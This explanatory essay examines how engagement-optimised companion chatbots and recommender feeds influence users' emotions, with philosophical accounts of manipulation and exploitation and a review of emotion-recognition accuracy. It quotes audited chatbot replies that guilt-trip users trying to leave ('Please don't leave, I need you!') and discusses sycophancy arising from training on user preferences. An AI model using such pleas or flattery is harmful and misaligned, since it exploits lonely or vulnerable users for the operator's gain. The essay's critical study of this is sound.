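# How engagement-optimised AI can exploit emotions, and what the ethics of affective computing says about safeguards

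## What engagement optimisation and affective computing are

Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a digital product so that people use it more. Affective computing is the study and building of systems that detect, interpret, simulate or respond to human emotion. They began separately, the first in the online media business and the second in a university laboratory. They overlap in any product that influences people's emotions to keep them using it.

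Companion chatbots, conversational AIs that people use as friends, partners or confidants, show the overlap. In one exchange, a user says it is time to log off and the chatbot replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that reply in an audit of popular companion apps. They then built their own chatbot for an experiment, and it told one participant who was trying to leave, "I fear being left alone again". The participant had already made clear that the conversation was over, but kept offering reassurance.

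Many people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. As De Freitas explained in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), a farewell is a voluntary signal that the user is about to leave, and a company that earns money from engagement is tempted to act on it.

### Engagement and why companies pay for it

Engagement is use measured by clicks, replies, session length and return visits. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey of conversational search systems and chatbots, describes a common practice of using the number of turns in a session as a short-term signal and the number of sessions per user as a long-term one. The main metric for XiaoIce, a social chatbot Microsoft released in 2014, was conversation-turns per session. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and Gao, 2018)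 reported an average of 23 and presented it as a success because it was higher than the figure for other chatbots and even for conversations between humans.

All of these numbers measure how much people use a product, but not why. The log looks the same whether someone stayed for an hour because the conversation helped or because leaving felt rude. Engagement is therefore a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether the product benefited the user.

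Companies optimise for the proxy because revenue follows it. Companion apps earn mostly from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that all three bring in more money when people use the product for longer. The link is most direct with advertising, where each extra minute leaves room for another advertisement. Subscription revenue depends on renewals, so the company needs customers who haven't left by the end of the month. Losing users, known as "churn", is a real problem for these firms. Many have session lengths that rival those of gaming platforms but still lose a large share of their users over time.

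### How a feed ranks posts and how a chatbot learns from ratings

A recommender system picks what to show a user from far more material than anyone could read. X (formerly Twitter) has published code for its "For You" feed. According to the company's description, the system gathers candidate posts both from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in different ways. The system combines these predictions into a single score for each post, giving some kinds of engagement more weight than others, and ranks the posts by score.

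The model learns from the user's own history of likes, replies and shares. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press account of the January 2026 release, X had by then removed every hand-designed feature and most of the system's rules of thumb. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, noted that earlier versions openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. The published code therefore reveals less than a reader might expect, because any preference in the ranking is now in the model's learned parameters, which cannot simply be read.

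Ranking also creates a feedback loop, which the think tank CFG describes in *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*. Each click or pause refines the system's profile of the user, and that profile shapes the next set of recommendations.

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make a good conversational partner, so developers train the model further on human ratings. People compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Ratings can also come from customers. Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, encourages its users to vote individual replies up or down.

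Developers can train a model on ratings, engagement metrics or both. A rater judges that one reply is better than another, while a session log shows only that the user kept typing. Training on either signal rewards replies that please users or keep them engaged in the moment. De Freitas and colleagues connect training on consumers' preferences with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users beyond what is true or good for them.

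### Affective computing

The field takes its name from *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report by Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Laboratory. Picard defined the subject as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Her 1997 book changed the last part to "deliberately influences", as Tuschling and Weber-Guskar note in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, their introduction to a journal issue on the field. Under the later wording, a system that stirs feelings by accident falls outside that part of the definition.

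Emotion had a poor reputation in computer science at the time, and Picard spent much of the report arguing that it belonged in the field. Picard drew on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with frontal-lobe damage had an impaired ability to feel and took far too long to make decisions that other people make easily. Picard also cited experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues, who reran classic studies of how people treat one another with a computer in place of one person, and repeatedly got the same results. Picard argued that if people already deal with computers socially, computers that recognise and express emotion will be easier to deal with.

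The report's best-known illustration is a computer piano teacher that can read the pupil's face and timing. If the pupil is interested and doing well, the teacher offers harder exercises. If it detects frustration and many mistakes, it slows down and encourages the pupil. Picard remarks that good teachers know frustration usually comes before quitting, and that they redirect the pupil at that point. A retention team at a companion app could use almost the same design to detect the feeling that precedes leaving and respond so that the person stays. The two cases differ in the purpose of staying, which cannot be determined from the mechanism alone.

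In *Affective Computing*, a retrospective on how the field began, Picard (2010) traced the original inspiration to a newspaper profile of the inventor Manfred Clynes. Clynes had built a "sentograph" to measure tiny changes in the pressure of a finger on a fixed button, and had found characteristic patterns for joy, anger, sadness and other states. In *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion*, Picard describes how the MIT group went on to build systems for sensing frustration, confusion, interest and distress, partly by letting users report their feelings and partly by picking up their expressions as they worked. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar date the field's breakthrough to around 2010, when facial recognition improved and wearable sensors for heart rate and skin resistance became easier to obtain. Since then affective computing has largely merged with machine learning. Worries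 about privacy and manipulation are as old as the field, and the 1997 book has a chapter on them.

Affective computing covers three abilities, which a product can have in any combination.

- Recognition is inferring what a person feels from signals such as face, voice, text, physiology or behaviour. A classroom system that flags frustrated pupils does this and need do nothing else.
- Simulation is producing the outward signs of an emotion, as when a chatbot's message reads "I missed you". The machine does not have to feel anything, and the field has not so far tried directly to build machines that do.
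- Influence is changing what the person feels. A film does it without any computing at all, and software can do it with or without the other two abilities.

Any system that recognises or simulates emotion needs a way to describe it, and two kinds of model are common. One uses named categories. The psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen proposed a small set of basic emotions, including happiness, anger, sadness, fear, disgust and surprise, which they took to be innate and to show in the face. Software can then recognise emotion by assigning each face to a category, such as anger. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues dispute the basis for this approach because they found too little evidence that particular expressions reliably go with particular emotions, which bears directly on how accurate such software can be.

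The other kind of model places a feeling on continuous scales, usually one for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and one for arousal (calm to agitated). Contentment is pleasant and calm, excitement is pleasant and agitated, and sadness is unpleasant and fairly calm. The scales capture degree, which a bare label does not, but they place fear and anger close together because both are unpleasant and agitated, even though a frightened person and an angry one need different responses. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar note that social chatbots have mostly recognised emotion through sentiment analysis, which in its simplest form sorts text into positive and negative and so measures valence only roughly.

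### Where the two meet

XiaoIce was designed to combine the two fields. Its "empathetic computing module" tracked users' feelings through a conversation, and the system could use the emotions it recognised to help keep the conversation going. Zhou and colleagues describe treating social chat as a chain of decisions and optimising the whole system for the expected number of turns. By the time of the paper, XiaoIce had communicated with more than 660 million users.

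Optimisation can produce emotional behaviour in a product that has no emotion detector. Suppose a user often replies to posts that make them angry. The ranking model has no variable for anger, but it learns from past replies which sorts of post this person responds to, and ranks more of them highly. CFG states more generally that recommenders tuned for engagement amplify material that provokes strong emotional responses, whether or not it is accurate. The same can happen in a chatbot, where a few of the many possible replies to a goodbye are plaintive. If users who receive a plaintive reply tend to write back, and the developer trains on whether users write back, plaintive replies become more frequent, even if nobody at the company has thought about loneliness.

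Even a product that follows a fixed script can make people emotionally attached to it. The Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy released in 1996, held a digital creature that died if its owner did not feed and tend it. The toy could not sense what its owner felt, yet owners became strongly attached to the creature even though they knew perfectly well that it was not alive. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle's explanation that objects which ask for care push on our "evolutionary buttons". Knowing that a chatbot is artificial does not seem to protect its users much better. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers, and found that this knowledge did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief.

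Large language models blur the line between detecting emotion and finding by chance what works. A model trained on human writing can detect distress in a message and adjust its tone, although no engineer built a component to do this. Some developers train for it deliberately. According to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), a growing number of systems learn to recognise, interpret and simulate feeling.

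It is often impossible to tell from a reply alone what caused it. "Please don't leave, I need you!" could result from training on engagement, a character description written by someone at the company, or a model imitating the needy lovers common in fiction. In their audit, De Freitas and colleagues recorded what six apps wrote but could not determine why. One of the apps, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, so they are not inevitable with this technology. Asking whether a product uses emotion recognition is too narrow a way to assess it, because a product that doesn't may still influence its users' emotions.

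### How many people use AI as a companion

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran the largest recent survey, questioning about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported the results in November 2026. A third of respondents (33%) had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look things up. Most of those with an AI companion did not rate the relationship highly. In most countries the most common rating was "medium", although almost half of Australians with a companion called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot show whether either causes the other.

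Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, got a similar figure from a separate survey in 11 countries. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of adolescents and young adults had an AI companion, and that most of those who did said they opened up to it more readily than to some friends or family members.

*Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who use Replika and ChatGPT, found that "companion" and "assistant" describe ways of using a chatbot better than they describe kinds of chatbot. Some people turned to ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, for company because it was always available. Counting only the users of companion apps will therefore miss many people who confide in an AI. The companion apps Chai and Character.ai have each had 10 million downloads from Google's app store, according to *Companion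 AI and Ethical Design*, though not everyone who downloads an app uses it regularly. About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to earlier research by De Freitas cited in the Harvard Gazette.

Younger children use these systems too. In June 2026 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 970 French children and teenagers aged 11 to 17 for *interface*, a European policy research group. Galissaire (2026) reports in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that 16% of the 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions, although most such services set a minimum age of 13 in their terms. Among children of that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Among teenagers who used AI companions, 59% said they spent longer on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose chatbots. Galissaire warns against reading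 this as addiction, since it is a self-reported feeling, not a diagnosis.

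## Deciding when emotional influence becomes exploitation

A teenager who spends longer with a chatbot than they would like may have a legitimate complaint against the company, or may only have a habit. Deciding which requires some account of what would make the influence wrong. A company can manipulate someone without exploiting them, or the reverse, because manipulation concerns how an influence works on a person, while exploitation concerns who profits from the person's weakness and whether the profit is fair.

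The companion app's "Please don't leave, I need you!" looks manipulative, and Picard's computer piano teacher looks harmless. The feed that has learned which posts make a user angry enough to reply is harder to judge. A good definition should explain these reactions or give a reason to revise them.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decisions by targeting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. People who later find out that they were manipulated feel "played". Manipulation differs from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes the alternatives.

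The feed fits this definition well, except for the intention. Few users know that the ranking responds to their anger, and they cannot see this in the posts. The piano teacher is a harder case, since a child may not notice that the exercises became easier because a camera picked up a frown. Susser and colleagues address this problem for "nudges", small changes in how options appear that steer people's choices. They ask both whether a nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or tries to correct it. The piano teacher's adjustment may be hidden, but it helps the pupil past the frustration.

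The plea is the hard case because the guilt trip is not hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that such cases defeat the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. He takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice feels guilty and cancels. She knows exactly what her father is doing, but it still seems manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who guilt-trip openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed, so strictly speaking they have only attempted manipulation. This is an odd way to describe Janice's case, because her father did get her to cancel the trip.

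A better argument is that the chatbot's influence is hidden because users see its plea but not why the app produces it. The app may produce it because similar replies delayed other people's departures during training. But if hiding this reason is what makes the plea wrong, a company could remove the wrong by explaining on a help page how replies are selected, even if users went on feeling just as guilty.

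The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, describes his account alongside rival accounts. He defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. For example, a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Guilt about leaving is appropriate when leaving hurts someone. Unless the chatbot has feelings that the user's leaving would hurt, its plea to stay produces guilt that does not suit the situation, whether or not the user sees through it.

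On this account, the feed's main fault is that a whole evening of its posts leads the user to give the subject more attention than it deserves. Each post might be acceptable on its own, because anger at a real injustice is appropriate. The piano teacher is acceptable as long as its praise is true.

Philosophers disagree about whose ideals determine whether influence is manipulative. Noggle's original 1996 account uses the influencer's own ideals. Janice's father sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, so by that standard he does not manipulate her. A designer who sincerely believed that users owe their AI companions loyalty would not count as manipulative either. Barnhill and others therefore use an objective standard, which suits an outside assessor better.

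Nagging and emotional blackmail raise a different problem, because they can work on someone whose beliefs and feelings are not mistaken. Noggle has more recently answered that such pressure leads people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether this will convince other philosophers. Noggle's answer does fit a familiar kind of user, who knows that the chatbot will not miss them but stays another half hour anyway.

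Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* describes the manipulator as someone who tries to influence a person effectively but is indifferent to whether the influence reveals reasons to them. A politician who gives voters sound arguments only because arguments win elections, and would use slogans if they worked better, is manipulative in this sense. A feed or chatbot tuned purely for engagement has the same fault, because the tuning preserves whatever keeps people there, whether or not it gives them a reason to stay. On this view, whether the piano teacher is manipulative depends on why its designers chose encouragement.

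Klenk's account is so broad that it counts some kind and harmless messages as manipulation. Suppose a company tests ten farewells and keeps the one that brings the most people back, which happens to be "Sleep well". On Klenk's view, the company has manipulated its users with that message. The account is useful for identifying a fault in how a company chose a message, but it leaves open whether the message harmed anyone.

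### Exploitation

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in the 1980s that exploiting a person means pressing an advantage when one ought to be protecting someone vulnerable. Two car dealers may bargain hard with each other, but not with someone who is in no state to bargain or who has stopped bargaining because they trust the other party. A user who confides in a companion app about a bereavement is in that position, so by Goodin's definition, a company exploits them if it uses what they said to sell a subscription.

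Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), treats exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argues that the victim may consent and even benefit. A tug captain who finds a sinking ship and demands a fortune for the tow exploits the crew, even though they agree to the price and end up better off than they would have been alone. Wertheimer's benchmark for a fair price is roughly what informed people would agree to in a competitive market, where neither side could use the other's special plight.

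On Wertheimer's view, a companion app's terms can be unfair even if lonely users are better off with the product than without it, as its defenders often argue. His benchmark is easy to apply to money. If an app raises the price for users who have become too attached to leave, they pay more than they would have agreed to at the start, even though nobody has deceived them. The benchmark is much harder to apply to users' time and personal disclosures, which have no market price. For these, Goodin's question of whether the company owed the user protection is more useful.

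On both views, it is wrong to use people's troubles to get more than fair dealing would allow. Neither view condemns everyone who earns a living from those troubles. Doctors and funeral directors, for example, do so honourably.

### Whose intention?

Suppose training has made an app's goodbye messages sound sad. The engineer who chose the training target never wrote a goodbye message, the raters only picked replies they liked, and the product manager only saw retention rise. Each can truthfully say they didn't set out to make anyone feel guilty.

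The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses nearly the same case, an algorithm that tries out content, layouts and notifications and keeps whatever maintains engagement. One could argue that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that it does, so the algorithm, which has no intent, didn't manipulate anyone. According to the entry, many readers will probably dislike both answers. Some philosophers compromise by calling the machine's influence "manipulation-like", and others blame the designers for taking too little care to prevent it.

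People, too, can manipulate others without being clear about their own aims. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, although Joan never consciously intends this. Marcia Baron thinks that aiming to get one's way while being reckless about the means is enough intent for manipulation. A company that trains its AI to retain users and does not read the resulting messages fits that description.

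Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so on their view the feed is manipulative only if someone meant it to work covertly. Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) describes Noggle's 1996 account as a theory of what an agent intentionally does to someone's attitudes, so that account has the same limit. An assessor can still use Noggle's ideals to ask whether the user's guilt is appropriate, whoever caused it.

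On Klenk's account, manipulation does not require an intention to mislead. It does require influence that is "non-accidental", to use a helpful term from Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*. An AI's plea that survived training because it kept people talking is non-accidental, even if nobody planned it. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina adds that believing manipulation requires intent can itself make matters worse. A charge of exploitation can also hold without a plan to deceive, because it depends on whether someone gains unfairly. Legal definitions of manipulation use their own criteria.

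Intent also becomes easier to establish over time. If an outside audit shows a company that its AI pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, and the company keeps that behaviour, it has chosen to do so.

### Disclosure and consent

Hidden influence is only part of the problem, so disclosure alone won't solve it. Susser and colleagues themselves doubt that a notice is enough, arguing that people need to understand who is influencing them, by what strategy and why. A banner that reads "You are chatting with an AI" doesn't give them this information. Namvarpour and colleagues found that users can still feel guilty even when they know they are chatting with an AI. A company can also test twenty wordings of the notice and keep the one that loses the fewest customers.

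Some kinds of consent can do more than others to justify emotional influence. Farina gives the example of someone who wants to run more often and asks a friend to text before each morning run. The texts influence the runner without manipulating them. Farina also imagines people who struggle to control an intense emotion and would welcome software that steered them away from it. In both cases the person chooses a particular influence in advance, for their own purpose, and can call it off, whereas accepting an app's terms of service involves no such choice or control.

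When a user consents also matters, because medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. If an AI has spent months pleading with a user not to leave, and the user has become attached as a result, their agreement to more pleading is poor evidence that the pleading was acceptable. On Wertheimer's view, even valid consent does not make an unfair bargain fair.

Companies may still reply that nobody forced the user to stay. Farina answers that surroundings shape behaviour more than people realise, citing classic experiments in social psychology. Some of that evidence is weak, and the Stanford prison experiment in particular has been severely criticised. But the answer to companies does not depend on these experiments, because the absence of force, as in the case of Janice and her father, rules out only coercion.

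It would be a mistake to assume that manipulated users can no longer decide for themselves. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue against Susser and colleagues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. They say that whether a technology reduces people's autonomy has to be tested empirically. An assessor who finds a manipulative design has therefore found a fault in the company's conduct, but still has to show how the design affected users.

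### Friends, free choice and paternalism

Friends, novels and therapists all move people's emotions, often on purpose, and few people object. This is a serious problem for any theory that counts every non-rational influence as manipulative. The encyclopedia entry lists more examples, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a date. Sarah Buss argues that courtship often involves manipulation and may even require it, and that someone who values their autonomy therefore need not want to avoid all manipulation.

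Emotional appeals are not wrong in themselves on any of the three accounts, and comparing the plea with a friend's helps to show why it is different. A friend who says "please stay, I've had a terrible day" is giving a true reason to stay. If the friend made up the terrible day, that is manipulation too. A novel can make readers weep, but they chose it for that, and the author cannot rewrite the next page when they are about to stop reading. A therapist does adjust to the client and earns money from the sessions, but also has professional duties and is supposed to work towards the client no longer needing them. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, which covers all these cases well but is difficult to apply to companion apps, partly because nobody has settled what the terms are.

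Adults are entitled to an affectionate machine if they want one, and nothing in these accounts implies that simulated affection is wrong in itself. But choosing affection is not the same as choosing every tactic that comes with it. Someone may enjoy hearing "I missed you" and still object to learning that the app becomes needier when they try to go to bed. The harder case is a user who has asked for a clingy or jealous character, as a reader might choose a gothic romance. Within the story, the character's pleas to stay are part of what the user asked for. They no longer are if the user steps out of the story to say that they have work tomorrow and the app keeps pleading in character.

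The paternalism objection is the strongest of these. Critics who call lonely people's choices manipulated may simply dislike those choices. Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, suggesting that they called sales practices manipulative because they themselves thought the resulting purchases irrational. The encyclopedia entry warns more generally that talk of protecting autonomy can be used to override it, especially for people outside the elite.

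Most remedies restrict the company rather than the user. A rule that stops companions from pleading with users who say goodbye still leaves every user free to talk all night. Limits on who may use a companion, or for how long, do restrict the user, so they need much better evidence of harm. Susser and colleagues hold that even purely benevolent manipulation harms people, because it leaves them unable to understand their own choices. Their criticism would apply to a chatbot that secretly steered lonely users towards making friends, but not to one that openly suggested it.

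### What UK adults objected to

Philosophers' intuitions about such cases may not be widely shared. In *On manipulation by emotional AI*, Bakir, Laffer and colleagues (2024) studied UK adults' views in two stages, both before ChatGPT was released.

In 2021 the researchers held ten online focus groups with 46 people. Three groups were made up of people aged 18 to 34, three of people over 65, two of disabled people and two of people from ethnic minorities. Because emotion profiling is abstract, a moderator led each group through an interactive story set in everyday places such as a bus station and a hire car. For most of the technologies in the story, participants made a simple choice about using them, then saw one fairly good outcome and one less good one. The moderators were not trying to draw out views on manipulation.

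Participants still repeatedly raised worries about exploitation in two settings: a social media feed that used a dancing polar bear to attract clicks to a faked video of David Attenborough, and a toy dinosaur that responded to a child's voice and face. A participant in one of the older groups suspected that the toy's maker would use it to detect when a child was struggling with reading, then sell the parents another product. There was little difference between the kinds of group.

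The second stage was an online survey in summer 2022 of 2,068 adults, demographically representative of the UK. It described ten uses of emotional AI, two of which raised the issue of manipulation.

| Statement | Comfortable or unconcerned | Don't know | Uncomfortable or concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using deepfakes and bots to promote political and social causes | 19% | 22% | 59% |
| These tools make it harder to know what is real | 9% | 19% | 72% |
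| An emotion-sensing toy sounds like fun | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| What the toy says to a child or advises | 13% | 24% | 63% |
| Where the toy's emotion data goes, and who could use it to sell more toys | 9% | 22% | 68% |

Older people were generally warier. Among those aged 25 to 34, 34% were comfortable with the political use of deepfakes and bots, compared with 5% of those over 75.

The wording probably made some answers more negative. Bakir and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have found the phrase "digital manipulation tools" more damning than intended, and that the questions about the toy combined several worries. The survey also covered children's toys and faked videos, not companion chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence of what people think about them. The answers about the toy are still informative. Respondents were split on whether a toy that reads emotions sounds like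 fun, but about two thirds were concerned when asked about what it might tell a child and who might profit from the data. They objected less to the emotion sensing itself than to its use on someone vulnerable for somebody else's benefit, which is closer to Goodin and Wertheimer than to the hidden-influence view.

### Four questions for an assessor

An assessor does not have to settle which theory is right. Four questions cover most of what the theories disagree about.

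*Does the influence use a vulnerability?* It does if it would be much less effective on someone without that vulnerability. Loneliness, grief and youth are obvious examples, but the ordinary reluctance to be rude is also one.

Emotional influence often benefits both the company and the user, so it helps to ask whether the company would keep a feature that made people happier but shortened their sessions.

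One test is whether the user would endorse the influence if someone explained it. The explanation has to include the mechanism, such as "the app writes this because replies like it kept other people talking". Goodin's early work on manipulation used a similar test of whether the interference goes against the person's presumed will. Attachment can distort users' answers, so people who have stopped using the product are worth asking too.

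*Can the user easily leave?* Even with a clear exit button, leaving may be hard because the user feels guilty or would lose a companion that has stored two years of their conversations.

No single feature is enough to show that emotional influence is exploitative, because therapy also works through vulnerability and every business gains from its customers. There is a strong case for calling the influence exploitative when it works through a weakness, the company takes most of the gain, and users would object if they knew how it worked. Such influence is worse when leaving is difficult, because users who do object cannot easily act on their objection.

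Here are the questions applied to three replies to a user who has said goodnight.

| | "Goodnight. Your chat is saved." | "Goodnight! Good luck at the interview tomorrow." | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | None | Slight: most people like being remembered | Guilt, and loneliness in some users |
| Who gains | The user | The user, and the company if they come back | Mainly the company |
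| Endorsement | Yes | Probably | Unlikely, unless the user asked for such a character |
| Leaving | Easy | Easy | Possible, but it feels like abandoning someone |

The plain reply raises no concern, and the pleading one fails every test. The warm reply is acceptable, but small changes would make it unacceptable. "Tell me how it goes" is ordinary politeness, whereas "I'll be worrying until I hear from you" uses something the user confided to make them feel obliged to return. A reviewer who approves warmth in general could easily miss the difference, so it is better to judge actual messages than a description of the chatbot's tone.

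Circumstances can also reverse the verdicts. If the user's goodbye reads like a suicide note, "Goodnight. Your chat is saved." would be the worst of the three replies. A reply that urges the user to keep talking would still work through their distress and attachment, but it would benefit them, and they would probably endorse it later.

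## Checking what a system can infer about a user's emotions

A chatbot can exploit lonely users even if it pleads with every user in the same words. It can do so more effectively if it can identify them, so an assessor needs to know what the system can infer about users' emotions, how often it is right and for which users. A vendor's accuracy figure may not show this, because it may measure only how well the software agrees with strangers about the emotion in a photograph.

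### From signal to action

Suppose a companion app has access to the phone's camera. Its route from a face to a response has six steps.

1. The signal is the raw recording, here a few seconds of video.
2. Features are measurements that the software takes from the signal. It finds the face, crops the picture and registers, for example, how far the eyebrows have moved. Researchers often describe such movements with the Facial Action Coding System, a numbered catalogue of visible muscle actions.
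3. Labels are the answers that people supply for the training examples, such as "sad" for a particular photograph.
4. The model learns from those examples which features go with which label.
5. The inferred state is the model's output for a new user, often a set of scores such as 70% sad and 20% neutral.
6. The action is what the product does next. It might suggest a break, alert someone or send an affectionate message.

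Each step can go wrong, including routine ones such as cropping the image. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five open-source models on studio photographs. Leaving a wider margin around each face cut three models' accuracy on young adults by 26 to 44 percentage points, and two of the three then recognised essentially no happy faces. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, compared a trained human coder with a commercial program that scores 25 facial actions, and found acceptable agreement on only 10. They used a single coder, so some of the disagreement may be human error.

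The labels used to train these systems are a more basic problem. Katirai (2023), in *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies*, reviewed 43 publications and noted that the emotions people feel, the emotions they express and the emotions others perceive can differ. Developers often pay strangers to label recordings. A model trained on those labels learns what observers perceive, so a high test score means it agrees with observers.

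| Signal | Label that developers commonly use | Correct label for a claim about feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The emotion that observers chose or a person posed | The person's own report at the time |
| Voice | The emotion that an actor performed or listeners heard | The speaker's own report at the time |
| Text | A reader's judgement of the message | The writer's own word for the feeling |
| Behavioural traces | The user's next action, such as a reply | The user's own report at the time |

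Self-reports have faults too. The wording of a question can affect the answer, and some people struggle to put feelings into words. But no instrument can replace them. According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), no bodily measurement reliably identifies a particular emotion. When people are angry, for instance, the electrical conductance of their skin can rise, fall or stay the same.

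### The dispute over faces

Barrett and colleagues examined the evidence that Ekman's basic emotions each have a characteristic facial expression. Software can reliably infer anger from a scowl only if angry people usually scowl and people who are not angry seldom do.

The evidence that people usually make the expected face when they feel an emotion is weak. A review by Barrett and colleagues cites an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected face appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In one study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters gave the eye-wrinkling smile that many psychologists have taken as a sign of real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with other people at the time. Most studies do not report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. Barrett and colleagues concluded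 that facial movements carry information, but that their meaning varies too much with the person, the situation and the culture to justify inferring an emotion from them.

Defenders of basic-emotion theory reply that they never claimed expressions match emotions perfectly. They hold that each emotion has a typical expression, which people may suppress, exaggerate or adapt to local custom. Some add that the older research was too crude, because researchers looked for six stereotyped faces when people feel and show many more emotions, often in blends.

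*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest body of data for this reply. The researchers collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to 2,185 short videos and reporting what they felt. The average facial reaction to a video was a good predictor of the average reported feeling, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan (1 would be perfect prediction). When the researchers used only one person's face, the correlation with the average feeling fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. They also told participants to use their faces expressively, which most people alone with a phone have no reason to do. Several of the researchers worked at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-sensing AI.

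These results can help a film studio that wants to know how an audience feels about a trailer. They offer much less support to an app that watches one user, and the two camps' numbers are similar on that point. An app might do better by recording the same user hundreds of times and learning their habits, but Cowen and colleagues averaged across people and did not test this.

Newer work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. Manokara and colleagues filmed 163 Dutch speakers, each alone in a room, describing times they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Five of the emotions, including awe and admiration, had no specific facial action that the researchers could measure. The others had at least one, but the links were small. For example, people raised their chins in 75% of the clips about pride, only 6% more often than in the clips overall. *A multi-level framework for the functions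 of emotions and their expressions*, an evolutionary account from September 2026, accepts that fear and anger have facial expressions but argues that jealousy, envy and regret appear to have no distinctive one. It also drops the older requirement that an evolved emotion have a universal expression.

Some apparent disagreements come from confusing different questions. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) separates how people move their faces, how accurately others infer the feeling behind the movement, and how others respond to the face regardless of what the person feels. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports 28 distinct dimensions in the meanings that 5,833 people in six countries gave to facial expressions they imitated and rated. This is evidence about what faces convey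 to others, but it doesn't show whether the person making the face feels the same thing.

### Voice

Software can infer emotion from a speaker's words or tone. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested six language models, five of which accept recorded speech. In one condition, the models received recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in various emotional tones, so only the tone indicated the emotion. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, choosing the right emotion for 34.9% of clips, against 12.5% for random guessing. It scored only 15.7% on laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds. Adding a transcript could lower accuracy. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, apparently because it gave more weight to the neutral words than to the tone.

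A model may hold information about a user's emotions that its answers don't show. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced speech through four open models, using recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. An encoder first turns the sound into numbers, and a simple classifier trained on those numbers identified the style 82% to 85% of the time. But when the researchers asked three of the models to describe the tone, the answers were right only 20% to 54% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. One model, Chroma, labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing.

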